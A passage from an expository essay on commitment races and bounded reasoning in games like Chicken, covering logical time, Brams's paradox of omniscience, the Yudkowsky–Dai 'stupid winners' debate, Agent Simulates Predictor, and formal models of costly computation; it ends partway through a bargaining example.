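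Ignorance of the theory that would lead Ann to give in to Bob is also the most harmful kind, because the same theory would help her see which commitments are foolish. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first heard of updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief even after learning more, he resolved to be one from then on. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that.

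### Moving logically first

Ann threw out her steering wheel before Bob chose. But if players can predict each other, the times at which they act don't reliably show who has effectively moved first.

Demski illustrates this with a chess player who considers moving her bishop, imagines the rest of the game, and sees herself lose, so she leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so Demski says it comes later in "logical time", even though the imagined game was never played. Likewise, a player who predicts her opponent's choice makes her own choice logically later than his. Two players who try to predict each other are competing to be later, though Demski remarks that in Chicken a player in a sense wants to be earlier. He warns that the idea is informal and shouldn't be taken too seriously.

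A player moves logically first if she settles her choice without computing the other's, so that his choice depends on hers, whatever the clock says. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) has a version of Chicken in which the two orders come apart. Let Bob be a perfect predictor who chooses before Ann does, and let her see his choice before she makes hers. By the clock he moves first. But he chooses by predicting how she would respond:

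- If she would swerve on seeing him go straight, he goes straight and she gets −1.
- If she would go straight even then, he swerves and she gets +1.

To get the +1, Ann has to be the sort of driver who would crash into a car she could see coming. If Bob predicts perfectly, she never has to crash. Suppose instead that he misjudges a fraction m of each sort of driver. A driver who always goes straight gets an average of (1 − m) − 10m, or 1 − 11m. A driver who does the opposite of what she sees Bob do gets an average of −(1 − m) + m, or −1 + 2m. Always going straight does better only if m is below 2/13, about 15%.

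Mistakes of this kind are hard to rule out. Demski notes that a prediction based on anything other than running the actual computation has some chance of being wrong. If Bob and Ann each run the other's program in full, each waits for the other and neither finishes. One of them has to guess instead, perhaps from how similar players have behaved in similar situations. A rough guess may be enough for Bob, who prefers to swerve whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Ann will go straight.

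Ann controls only one of the definition's two parts. She can settle her choice without working out Bob's, but she can't make him work out hers. If he doesn't, neither choice depends on the other, and they are playing ordinary Chicken, each choosing without knowing what the other will do.

### The blindfold

Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay disputed how much a player can achieve by refusing to look. One objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, which the other side can refuse to do. For example, Ann can put on a blindfold if Bob means to throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out a wheel.

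If Ann is blindfolded, Bob gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, because she can't see him do it and decides from her prior belief. If she thinks he has less than a 10% chance of going straight, she goes straight, and without a wheel he can't avoid the crash. If she thinks the chance is higher, she swerves, and he could have won by going straight with the wheel still in his hands.

The commenter thought Ann could do even better by adding a laser scanner that beeped to tell her whether Bob had swerved. She still couldn't see whether he had a steering wheel, but she might avoid a crash. Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. Like the hidden camera, the scanner lets Ann adjust to Bob when he can't adjust to her. The commenter answered that Ann wouldn't necessarily lose, because a blindfolded driver can still swerve,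 and that going without a scanner helps Bob only if Ann knows he has none.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that each driver's best choice of equipment depends on what they expect the other to bring. If each expects the other to bring a scanner, both may leave theirs at home and crash.

The two then turned to acausal bargaining, in which agents who may never communicate reach something like a deal because each can work out what the other would do. The commenter argued that here either player can destroy the channel between them by not simulating the other. Kokotajlo replied that this closes the channel in only one direction. If Ann doesn't simulate Bob, she can't work out what he would do, but he can still simulate her, and her commitments can affect him only if he does. Kokotajlo added that not simulating the other player seems to be a commitment itself. Ann commits to acting on her prior beliefs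 and hopes that Bob will see this and adapt.

The commenter seems right that a blindfold protects Ann from commitments Bob hasn't yet made. But Kokotajlo replies that the blindfold can itself work as a commitment. If Bob can see it and knows that Ann expects him to yield, he has much the same reason to swerve as if she had thrown out her wheel. Both drivers would then want to be the one seen wearing a blindfold.

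### Deciding what not to work out

Ann can leave a letter unopened because she can see from the envelope who sent it. Avoiding a thought is harder. To decide that knowing whether Bob is going straight would be dangerous, she has to consider what she would do if he were, and by then she has worked out her best response. She may also reach an easy answer before she has decided whether she wants it, just as anyone who knows the multiplication table knows the last digit of 7 × 7 on reading it.

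*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally offered a simple solution: a player should not simulate the other side until she has committed herself. She would have little need to rush, since she could think for as long as she liked before doing so. Its writer soon became less sure, because the solution assumes that a player can think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side so accurately that its threats start to work on her. The writer still gave it a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw.

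Ann can avoid part of the difficulty by adopting a general rule, before she meets any other drivers, never to predict what they will do. Her reason is that some drivers will exploit her if they know she'll adapt to them, which she can understand without knowing anything about Bob. In a later comment on his essay, Kokotajlo similarly suggested that an artificial agent could keep learning in general while putting off most thought about what potentially hostile agents might do.

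Such a rule can cover questions about an opponent's move and resolve, because Ann can recognise those questions without answering them. It doesn't help with her own best response in a game as simple as Chicken, because she sees that response as soon as she reads the payoffs. It can't cover the general theory either, because she needs some of that theory to see why the rule is worth having.

The rule also makes her ignore harmless information. If the oncoming car is the driverless one from the previous section, the rule costs her the 0.9 she would have gained by predicting it. If the driver is Bob, and he knows about the rule and yields to it, it raises her payoff from −1 to 1. With a fraction d of Bobs among the cars she meets, the rule pays when

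2d > 0.9(1 − d), so d > 0.31.

Ann would do better to predict only those cars whose behaviour doesn't depend on hers. She can do this if a glance shows her that nobody is driving. But if she has to examine Bob's program to find out whether it responds to her, she may learn that it goes straight whatever she does. If she swerves in response, Bob has a reason to install that program.

The flaw that the 2025 post's writer found is a subtler form of this problem. A player might make an exception for opponents who made themselves immovable before they could know that she would yield to them, reasoning that the exception can't have encouraged them. But if players make this exception, an opponent can still win by becoming immovable, as long as he doesn't know that it is a winning strategy.

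Ann could instead think for at most ten seconds, say, and then act, so that she wouldn't have to sort questions into safe and dangerous ones. But a time limit mainly rules out long computations, and predicting a program that always goes straight takes almost no computation. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepts that opponents as simple as rocks win in thought experiments. It denies that they matter in practice, because a rock with any real power must have a more intelligent maker, who is the one you are really bargaining with. This argument helps Ann only if she can hold out against the maker after seeing what he has made, and a ten-second limit wouldn't prevent her from seeing it.

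## The argument that the player who reasons less should win

So far Ann could have thought harder and chose not to. If that helps her, a driver who isn't capable of much thought should do at least as well, because Bob needn't suspect her of working out the answer in secret. Taken literally, this means that the worse reasoner should beat the better one. With Ann as the weaker reasoner and Bob as the stronger, the argument goes like this:

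1. Bob can predict what Ann will do.
2. Ann can't predict what Bob will do.
3. Ann therefore chooses without regard to Bob's choice.
4. Bob knows this, so he does best to yield.
5. Ann therefore wins.

The same argument would be unconvincing if made about chess, where the better reasoner usually wins. Either one of its steps is wrong, or it relies on a feature of Chicken that chess lacks.

### The paradox of omniscience

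The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), considered the extreme case of this difference between the players, in which an ordinary person plays against a "superior being", perhaps a god, who foresees what the person will choose. In Chicken, the person goes straight, and the superior being, foreseeing this, swerves to lose 1 rather than 10. This only works if the person knows about the foresight, just as Ann's hidden camera only hurt her once Bob had found out about it.

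There are 78 essentially different games in which two players have two actions each and never rank two outcomes equally. Brams found that the paradox can occur in six of them, including Chicken. In two more, the person finishes ahead of the superior being but doesn't get his own favourite outcome. So foresight is a handicap in only a small share of these games, though the count doesn't show how often people face such games in real life.

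Brams thought he could resolve the paradox by letting the players keep moving. In his theory of moves, the drivers' first choices only fix where play starts. Either driver may then switch, the other may switch in reply, and so on. They collect their payoffs only when the driver whose turn it is decides to stay put. Suppose Bob is the one with foresight, and play starts where the paradox leaves him, with Ann going straight (+1) and Bob swerving (−1):

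- Bob switches to going straight, which puts both of them at −10.
- Ann would sooner have −1 than −10, so she switches to swerving.
- Bob now has +1 and stays put.

Ann can foresee this, so she would like to swerve before Bob switches. Both then get 0, and neither will want to change strategy. If Bob went straight from there, Ann could go straight too, and he would then have to back down and accept −1. Brams uses the term "nonmyopic equilibrium" for an outcome that far-sighted players won't leave, and in Chicken both players swerving is one.

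Bob's foresight no longer makes him lose, but much now depends on who switches first. In the second edition of his book, *Superior Beings If They Exist How Would We Know?* (2007), Brams grants that his resolution generally favours the stronger or quicker player and may seem unfair to the other. The other player still gets at least his security level (−1 in Chicken), which is the most he can guarantee himself whatever his opponent does.

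This is hard to apply to cars, because the drivers would have to pass through the crash and come out unharmed. Two governments might do something similar if both mobilised their armies until one stood down. In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", which presumably means games in which each player chooses once and the matrix gives the result. He adds that omniscience isn't the only divine attribute that can be a strategic liability. Jordan seems right about Chicken as people usually define it, because Brams avoids the paradox by having the superior being play a different game.

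### What the weaker driver has to know

An omniscient opponent can predict Ann by definition, but one who is only cleverer than she is may not be able to. He has to know how she makes decisions, and if she decides by rolling a die, no amount of computation will let him predict the result. This is less of a problem in Chicken, because Ann wants him to predict her and so has no reason to roll a die.

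The inference that Ann will win because she chooses without regard to Bob's choice is weaker. As before, her prior belief about Bob may lead her to swerve, and then Bob, the stronger reasoner, wins.

So the argument works only if Ann has a reason to go straight, and the obvious one is that Bob will predict her move and adapt. But that is a prediction about Bob. Ann can't trace his reasoning step by step, but she has to know roughly how he will respond to her. Otherwise she would have no reason to expect him to yield.

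How confident she has to be depends on what Bob does when he fails to predict her. Let k be the probability that he predicts her correctly and chooses his best response. Suppose that otherwise he goes straight one time in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium, which gives Ann −0.1 whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are then

going straight: k − 0.1(1 − k)

swerving: −k − 0.1(1 − k)

Going straight is better for her by 2k, where k is the chance that Bob can predict her, so even a small chance is enough reason to go straight. If instead he always goes straight when he fails to predict her, going straight gives her k − 10(1 − k) and swerving gives her −1, so going straight is better only if k is above 9/11, or about 82%.

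Another problem with the argument is that yielding is best for Bob only once Ann's choice is fixed. She chose to go straight because she expected him to yield, and she would have swerved if she had expected him to go straight whatever she did. Bob would therefore gain by being a driver who doesn't yield to this sort of opponent, as long as Ann could tell that about him before she chose. His ability to predict her doesn't determine whether his choice depends on hers or hers on his.

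### Yudkowsky and Dai on "stupid winners"

Two writers on decision theory argued about this in August 2009. The argument began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which outlined a theory he had been developing. The theory's main rule is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it is carrying out, everywhere that computation takes place. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Someone who learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088 can conclude that the one on Venus does too, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an agent that knows its opponent is running the same decision procedure can expect the opponent to reach the same decision.

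Timeless decision theory is meant to do better than causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action will cause and treats an opponent's independent choice as fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects because it gets 1 more that way whatever the opponent does, but two timeless agents that recognise each other cooperate.

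Wei Dai, who had proposed an early version of updateless decision theory, replied with a game that the cruder agent wins. An all-powerful being called Omega has built two timeless agents, which can't modify themselves, and asks you to submit a third player. Omega's agents can read your player's source code. Omega then picks two of the three players at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither knows which opponent it faces.

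Suppose you submit a causal agent, which will defect. Each of Omega's agents has an even chance of facing yours and an even chance of facing the other, which will make the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and your agent gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless agent, all the agents would have cooperated and yours would have got 5.

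Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma but thought it fell outside the class of problems his theory was designed for, in which the payoff depends only on the decision an agent makes. Omega's agents respond to how their opponent reasons. He also asked what would happen if Omega's agents decided to defect whenever someone submitted a causal agent. The causal agent would then get 1 instead of 6, and you would do better to submit a timeless one. But if you submitted the causal agent anyway, Omega's agents would get only 1 instead of 2.5. The outcome therefore depends on whether you or they settle on a policy first, and Yudkowsky regarded the question of who gets to do so as an open problem.

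Yudkowsky then argued that a rational agent has no reason to regret extra computing power, which it can leave unused, or extra knowledge, since it can still follow the strategy it would have chosen without it. If an agent does have such regrets, he thought, something is wrong with its decision theory.

This principle leaves out what the opponent knows. Once Bob knew about Ann's hidden camera, ignoring the picture only made her worse off. Ignoring it helps her if Bob knows that she is ignoring it. Dai raised this difficulty, among others, including that opponents may reason the same way and also compute less. An opponent who can't simulate you may not trust you to hold back. But if you don't have much computing power and your opponent knows it, you seem to get the advantage of moving logically first without having to prove anything.

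Yudkowsky answered that computing power was a distraction, because his theory needs hardly any in simple problems. Each agent considers how the other would respond to it, and this loop ends quickly. An agent too weak to complete it couldn't apply the theory at all. In his view, the players are competing over whose choice depends on the other's, and he found it odd to imagine them competing to be stupider. Since both want to move logically first, he expected that neither would. He thought the result might resemble the mixed equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves, but hadn't worked this out.

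Dai asked why the theory led to "stupid winners". Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet convinced him it did. But he said a central intuition behind his theory was that more power, knowledge or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent. He was therefore using this idea as a standard for theories to meet, and hadn't proved that his own met it. He also conceded that his theory was incomplete about logical order. Dai suspected that filling this gap wouldn't fully solve the problem.

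In Yudkowsky's best argument, an agent that cooperates with most opponents may sometimes lose to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it, but that doesn't make the cardboard more rational. If nobody in particular wrote it, the cardboard does move logically first, but it can't adapt to anything. If you wrote "defect" on it because you expected the other players to cooperate anyway, you were reasoning about their response, so it isn't clear that the cardboard moves first, because they may be responding to you.

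Yudkowsky seems right about Chicken itself. The game takes almost no computation, and a stronger reasoner could adopt a policy of not yielding just as easily. But Dai's point about evidence still holds. Bob may find it easier to believe that a simple machine won't respond to him than to believe a clever driver who says she has decided not to.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In another of Dai's examples, extra computing power hurts both players. Two similar agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first. Before running the simulation, the second agent could treat the first's move as linked to its own. Once it knows the first's move, it no longer can, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects as well, so each gets 1 instead of 5.

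Another participant asked why the second agent would provoke this. Dai replied that the agent has no choice in his formulation, because a separate part of it does the mathematics and gives the most accurate answer it can. Yudkowsky's advice to use less computing power doesn't help an agent built this way.

In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher reduced such cases to a simpler problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, which Vladimir Slepnev posted publicly the following year. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. Agents who take only the opaque box therefore tend to leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both tend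 to leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists still recommend taking both, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

In Drescher's version, the predictor can't simulate the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent, which is updateless, can simulate the predictor in full:

- The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the predictor has filled the opaque box.
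- It now regards the contents as settled. Whatever they are, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it takes both.
- The predictor can't follow the simulation, but it knows that the agent will run one and what the agent will conclude from it. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.

The agent gets $1,000. An agent that took only one box, and that the predictor could recognise as doing so, would get $1,000,000.

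Slepnev made this precise by treating the agent and the predictor as searches for mathematical proofs. The agent examines every proof up to some length and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor examines only much shorter proofs, but it may assume that the agent's axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. The predictor knows that the agent will prove that the opaque box contains some amount X, and therefore that taking one box gives X and taking both gives X + 1,000. The agent would take one box only if it also proved that doing so gives more than X + 1,000. If it then took one box, the two proofs would contradict each other, which the predictor has assumed can't happen. So the predictor predicts that the agent will take both.

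*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions of Newcomb's problem that differ in which advantage the agent has and which the predictor has. The versions use Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

| The agent searches | The predictor searches | The agent takes | The agent gets |
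|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent can't run through the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove in ZFC that it takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor will find any such proof and fill the box, so the agent can prove that taking one box gives it $1,000,000. It can't prove that anything gives it more, so it takes one box.

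In the bottom row, the predictor's search is limited and the agent can trace it to the end. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both gives $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both gives $1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both. The predictor can prove in advance that the agent will take both in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent with the smaller search gets a thousand times as much money. But it also has the stronger axioms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. A commenter pointed out that the agent in the bottom row can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, rather than proving that it would yield a million.

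Agent Simulates Predictor differs from the argument about Chicken in two ways. First, the weaker reasoner predicts the stronger one, though from general principles instead of by simulation, much as Ann has to when she expects Bob to yield. Second, the predictor isn't competing for the money, so nobody gains the $999,000 that the agent loses because of its computing power.

Another commenter thought the problem was no longer like Newcomb's, because the payoff depends on more than the agent's final decision. If two agents both take one box, the first because of an argument the predictor can follow and the second after a long simulation the predictor can't follow, the predictor may fill the box only for the first. This objection resembles Yudkowsky's objection to Dai's game. It may be a fair defence of a theory built for simpler problems, but bargainers commonly judge each other by how they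 seem to reason, so a player can't count on opponents to look only at her final decision.

To benefit from not running the simulation, the agent has to be one that the predictor can tell won't run it. An agent that doesn't know what is in the box might well take only one box, but if the predictor knows only that the agent could run the simulation, it may leave the box empty anyway. Dai wondered whether, in complaining about stupid winners, he was like someone who takes both boxes and then asks why the fools who took one keep getting rich.

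### Games in which it is better to predict

In 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that moving logically second always seemed to be a disadvantage and asked for counterexamples, which other people soon supplied. One commenter objected that it only looked like a disadvantage because of the examples people had been choosing. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plan has an advantage if the enemy doesn't know hers. Reaching a hill first can also help, but that means being first in time. A general who arrives first because she worked out where the enemy was going has moved logically second.

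Rock-paper-scissors is an even simpler counterexample. If Bob can predict that Ann will play rock, he plays paper and wins. One participant tried to preserve the first mover's advantage with a conditional strategy, such as playing rock if the opponent plays scissors. Someone replied that the opponent could pick a move by computing a huge number of digits of pi. A player who couldn't do that computation couldn't carry out the conditional strategy, so the player who could compute more would win.

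They also discussed a tournament between programs that can read each other's code and have exactly equal computing time. A program could start with a number and repeatedly apply a scrambling function with no known shortcut until its time was nearly up. It would then play rock, paper or scissors according to the remainder when the last result is divided by 3. An opponent with the same amount of time couldn't finish that calculation and still have time to use the answer. Here each player uses all its available computation to avoid being predicted, which is the reverse of what Ann wants in Chicken.

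The payoffs account for the difference. If Bob can predict Ann, she can pick any action a and expect him to choose his best response to it, b(a). The most she can get is

max over a of u(a, b(a)).

Being predicted is an advantage if this is more than she would get when Bob has to guess. In Chicken, Bob's best response to her going straight is to swerve, which gives her +1. In rock-paper-scissors, his best response to any move is the one that beats it. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, Ann's payoffs are:

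| | Bob predicts Ann | Neither predicts the other | Ann predicts Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | +1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The Chicken row assumes that each driver knows who can predict whom. In any zero-sum game, Bob's gain is Ann's loss, so letting him predict her exact move can never help her. If he can predict only the probabilities of her moves, it needn't hurt her either, because she can play each of the three moves a third of the time and still average 0.

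So Ann gains only if she has an action to which Bob's best response is better for her than what he would do if he were guessing. Bob can gain too. If they have lost each other in a city and both want to meet, his ability to predict where she will go helps them both. In games like Chicken, the weaker reasoner wins against the stronger because each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way than have neither do so.

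The commenter's other counterexample, haggling over a price, works differently. If neither the buyer nor the seller is sure what something is worth, each may want the other to name a price first. Suppose a seller doesn't know whether her painting is worth $100 or $10,000, and a buyer opens with $4,000. She learns a lot from his offer about the painting as well as about him. She benefits from going second because of what she learns about the painting, and she would benefit even if he had no idea how she would respond.

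Many conflicts contain both sorts of game. A government may want a rival to work out that it will defend a border, since the rival's best response is then to stay away, but it won't want the rival to work out where along the border its troops are.

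## Formal models in which less computation is an advantage

Dai and Yudkowsky argued from small examples, and much of their dispute was about what each player could compute and what the other player knew about that. Economists and computer scientists have built models that define both precisely. Some models limit how much a player can compute, some lower her payoff for computing, and some let one player run a copy of the other.

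### A limited player against an unlimited one

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet's *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989) studies repeated games in which one player can use only finite automata and the other has no such limit. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, and its only memory is the state it is in. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's action then determines the next state.

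Suppose Ann has to play through an automaton, and Bob, who doesn't, knows which one she has chosen. Both care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Bob can keep the automaton repeating a cycle of states for as long as he likes. Chen (2010) notes in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* that the best reply to an automaton earns the highest average payoff of any cycle the player can reach.

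If they are playing Chicken and Ann's automaton has a single state, in which it goes straight, Bob does best to swerve in every round. Ann gets 1 each time and he gets −1, as if she had thrown out her steering wheel. With a few more states, she can demand more complicated concessions. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other gets 0. Ann could use this automaton, starting in state 1:

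| State | Ann's action | Next state if Bob cooperates | Next state if Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defect | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Defect | 1 | 5 |

Bob has three sensible ways to respond:

- If he always defects, he gets 1 per round.
- If he always cooperates, he gets 0, 0, 0 and 5, which averages 1.25.
- If he cooperates until Ann does and then defects, he gets 0, 0, 0 and 6, and then has to accept another 0 in state 5 before she starts again. That averages 1.2.

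So Bob always cooperates, even though Ann defects in three rounds out of four. She averages 5.75, more than the 5 she would get if both always cooperated.

Bob doesn't need to know Ann's automaton in advance, provided that his moves can take it from any state to any other. He can experiment with different sequences of moves, discard every automaton that doesn't fit Ann's responses, and play the best cycle of one that does. If he spends an ever smaller share of the rounds experimenting, the experiments don't affect his long-run average. He therefore has a single strategy that does as well as possible against every automaton of this kind. Ann can expect him to use it, so she picks the automaton whose best cycle for him is also very good for her.

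Ann's advantage comes from a limit, but a small memory alone isn't enough. Chen describes a "grim trigger" automaton with only two states, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. If Ann might be using this automaton, a single experimental defection by Bob could end her cooperation for good, so he no longer has one strategy that is best against everything she might do. Ann also has to count on Bob to adapt, as in a single game of Chicken. If she expected him to go straight in every round, her best automaton would be one that always swerves.

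Having fewer states can also hurt a player. Chen discusses an earlier model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which players prefer the simpler of two automata that earn the same payoff. Two grim triggers cooperate forever and never use their second state. If Ann drops hers to save memory, her machine always cooperates, and Bob can switch to one that always defects. With the payoffs above, her payoff then falls from 5 to 0. Chen therefore proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which a player simplifies her machine only if this won't give the other player a reason to change his.

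### Paying for computation

A limit makes some machines unavailable, whereas a price leaves them all available and makes some of them not worth using. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, model this by having each player choose a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The machine receives the player's private information t and produces an action a. It also has a complexity c, which might stand for its running time, the memory it uses or the length of its program. A player's payoff is then

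u(t, a, c),

where t, a and c may include the other players' information, actions and complexities as well as her own. The machines are in equilibrium if nobody can raise her expected payoff by switching to another one.

The first example has only one player. Ann sees a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or pass. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Under standard game theory, she should work out the answer however long the number is. But if working it out costs her k dollars, answering leaves her with 2 − k, so she should pass once k is above 1. For numbers around 2^100, guessing is worse than passing, because about 3% of the odd ones are prime and always saying "not prime" would lose her about $27 on average.

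Ann computes less here, but nobody is responding to her. If someone gave her a faster computer for free, she would use it and get $2.

Whether the number is prime is a logical fact, which makes it awkward to describe what Ann doesn't know. For any given number, either a machine that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "not prime" gives the right answer without computing anything, but Ann can't tell which to choose. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) let her give some probability to "impossible" states of the world, in which a number that isn't prime counts as prime. They can then apply ordinary expected utility to someone who hasn't finished a calculation.

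#### A game without an equilibrium

A price on computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium at all. Halpern and Pass return to rock-paper-scissors and suppose that a machine that always plays the same move costs 1, while a machine that randomises costs 2:

- If Ann's machine randomises, she should replace it. Whatever Bob's machine does, some single move earns her at least as much on average and costs 1 less.
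- The same is true of Bob, so in an equilibrium neither of them randomises.
- If both always play the same move, at least one of them isn't winning, and he or she could win by changing moves.

Without the penalty for randomising, both players would play each move a third of the time and neither could gain by changing. The penalty helps neither player. Halpern and Pass (2014) prove in *Algorithmic Rationality* that, under some technical conditions, an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no penalty.

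They also show that the problem can arise without a special penalty for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty, and the machines randomise by tossing a fair coin. A machine that makes at most T tosses has 2^T equally likely sequences to assign to the three moves. Since 2^T isn't divisible by 3, it can't play each move exactly a third of the time, and the opponent can gain slightly by always playing whichever move does best against it. After thousands of tosses the gain is far too small to matter, so the players can come very close to an equilibrium without reaching one.

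If predicting a player's moves takes effort, he may be able to play predictably without being exploited. Halpern and Pass mention a study by Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001), which found that professional tennis players switch too often between serving to the left and to the right. An opponent could in principle exploit this pattern. But if working it out would take some of his concentration, he may do better not to try, and then the server has no reason to randomise properly.

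#### A price that works as a promise

The Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times is the clearest example of a player benefiting from a penalty on their own computation. Halpern and Pass use different payoffs here. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Without the penalty, both players should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start, so in the only equilibrium outcome, both defect in every round.

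A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then repeats her opponent's previous move. Halpern and Pass count this as using no memory, because each machine receives the opponent's last move as an input. To do better against tit for tat, a player has to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which requires her to count rounds. If using memory lowers her utility by more than defecting at the end would raise it, she won't count.

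Suppose there are 20 rounds, each round's payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, and using memory costs 0.6. The totals are then:

| Who pays for memory | Ann's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −23.7 | −23.7 |
| Only Ann | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Both | 23.7 | 23.7 |

In the middle row, Ann plays tit for tat, and Bob does too, except that he defects in the last round. He gets slightly more than she does because he can count the rounds. But she does far better than if memory were free for both of them, because he can rely on her not to defect near the end. These good outcomes aren't guaranteed, since defection by both players throughout is an equilibrium in every row.

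The price has the same effect as a promise to cooperate until the end. In Chicken, by contrast, Ann wants to convince Bob that she won't give way.

### Thinking that costs too much and thinking that does harm

Halpern and Pass also define what a piece of information is worth to someone who has to compute. In their example, a safe contains a number between 1 and 1,000 that would earn Ann $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits, and she has time to try 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Learning the first 20 digits would leave only 2^20 to try, so her expected winnings would rise from about $0.95 to $1,000,000. By the usual definition this information is worthless, because it doesn't make her any better at guessing the number in the safe.

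To capture this, they compare the best machine she could choose before the information arrives with the best she could choose afterwards. Let M be a machine, u(M) its payoff after the cost of running it, and q what she might learn. The value of computational information is

E[ max over M of E(u(M) | q) ] − max over M of E(u(M)),

where E stands for an average over what she thinks might be true. (If there are infinitely many machines there may be no best one, and Halpern and Pass then use the least upper bound.)

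This value can't be negative. Good's proof that free information can't hurt someone choosing alone also applies when she chooses a machine instead of an action, because she can still choose the machine she would have chosen without the information.

The formula gives the most she should pay for the information, so acquiring it can still leave her worse off if she pays more. Another of their examples shows how the effort of computing can cancel a large benefit from information. Ann gets 100 if she correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100, and 0 otherwise, so without help her expected payoff is 1. An informant who answers seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99 to her, because she can find the number by halving the range each time. Suppose the informant instead sends her the product of two large primes and will reveal the number only if she finds the primes. She could still learn the number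 in principle, but the calculation might take so much effort that the informant is worth nothing to her.

In these examples, thinking can only cost too much. To see how it can do harm even when it is free, go back to Chicken and suppose that Ann can work out Bob's move at a cost of c before making her own. By the figures for the hidden camera, she gets −0.1 without the answer, 0.8 − c if she works it out secretly, and −1 − c if Bob knows in advance that she will. The total effect of working it out when he knows is

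0.9 − 1.8 − c.

The 0.9 is what she gains by using the answer if Bob behaves as before, and it is the only part of the benefit that the one-person formula measures. The 1.8 is what she loses because Bob now always goes straight. When c is above 0.9, working out the answer leaves her worse off even if she can do it in secret. If Bob knows about it, she is worse off even when c is 0.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether Ann would want a faster computer if she were given one free and in public. She would if thinking merely uses too many resources, but not if thinking itself harms her. In that case, she might even pay to have Bob see her get rid of the computer she has.

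The table for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows that the result for one person fails in Halpern and Pass's games. If only Ann were penalized for using memory, her total would be 22.7. Removing this penalty on her computation, so that neither player had one, would lower her total to −23.7.

### Bargainers who have to divide their computing time

Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm's *Bargaining with Limited Computation* (2001) is about two agents who each have a difficult problem to solve and could gain by pooling them into a joint problem, which is also difficult. Two delivery companies, for example, could each plan their own routes or share their vans. Until a deadline, each agent can spend its computing time on its own problem, the other's problem or the joint one. They then decide whether to adopt a joint plan and how to divide its value.

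Larson and Sandholm call an outcome a "deliberation equilibrium" if neither agent could gain by changing how it divides its computing time or how it bargains. They show that some cases have no such equilibrium without randomising, and that in others both agents would prefer another feasible outcome to the only equilibrium outcome.

Some simple numbers show why Ann might work on Bob's problem instead of her own. Suppose they already have a joint plan worth 10, and Ann will make Bob a final offer. If he refuses, each falls back on a separate plan. Hers is worth 1. His is equally likely to be worth 2 or 6, and only he knows which. He accepts any offer that at least matches it. Ann has one hour of computing time left:

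| How Ann uses the hour | What she offers | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 |
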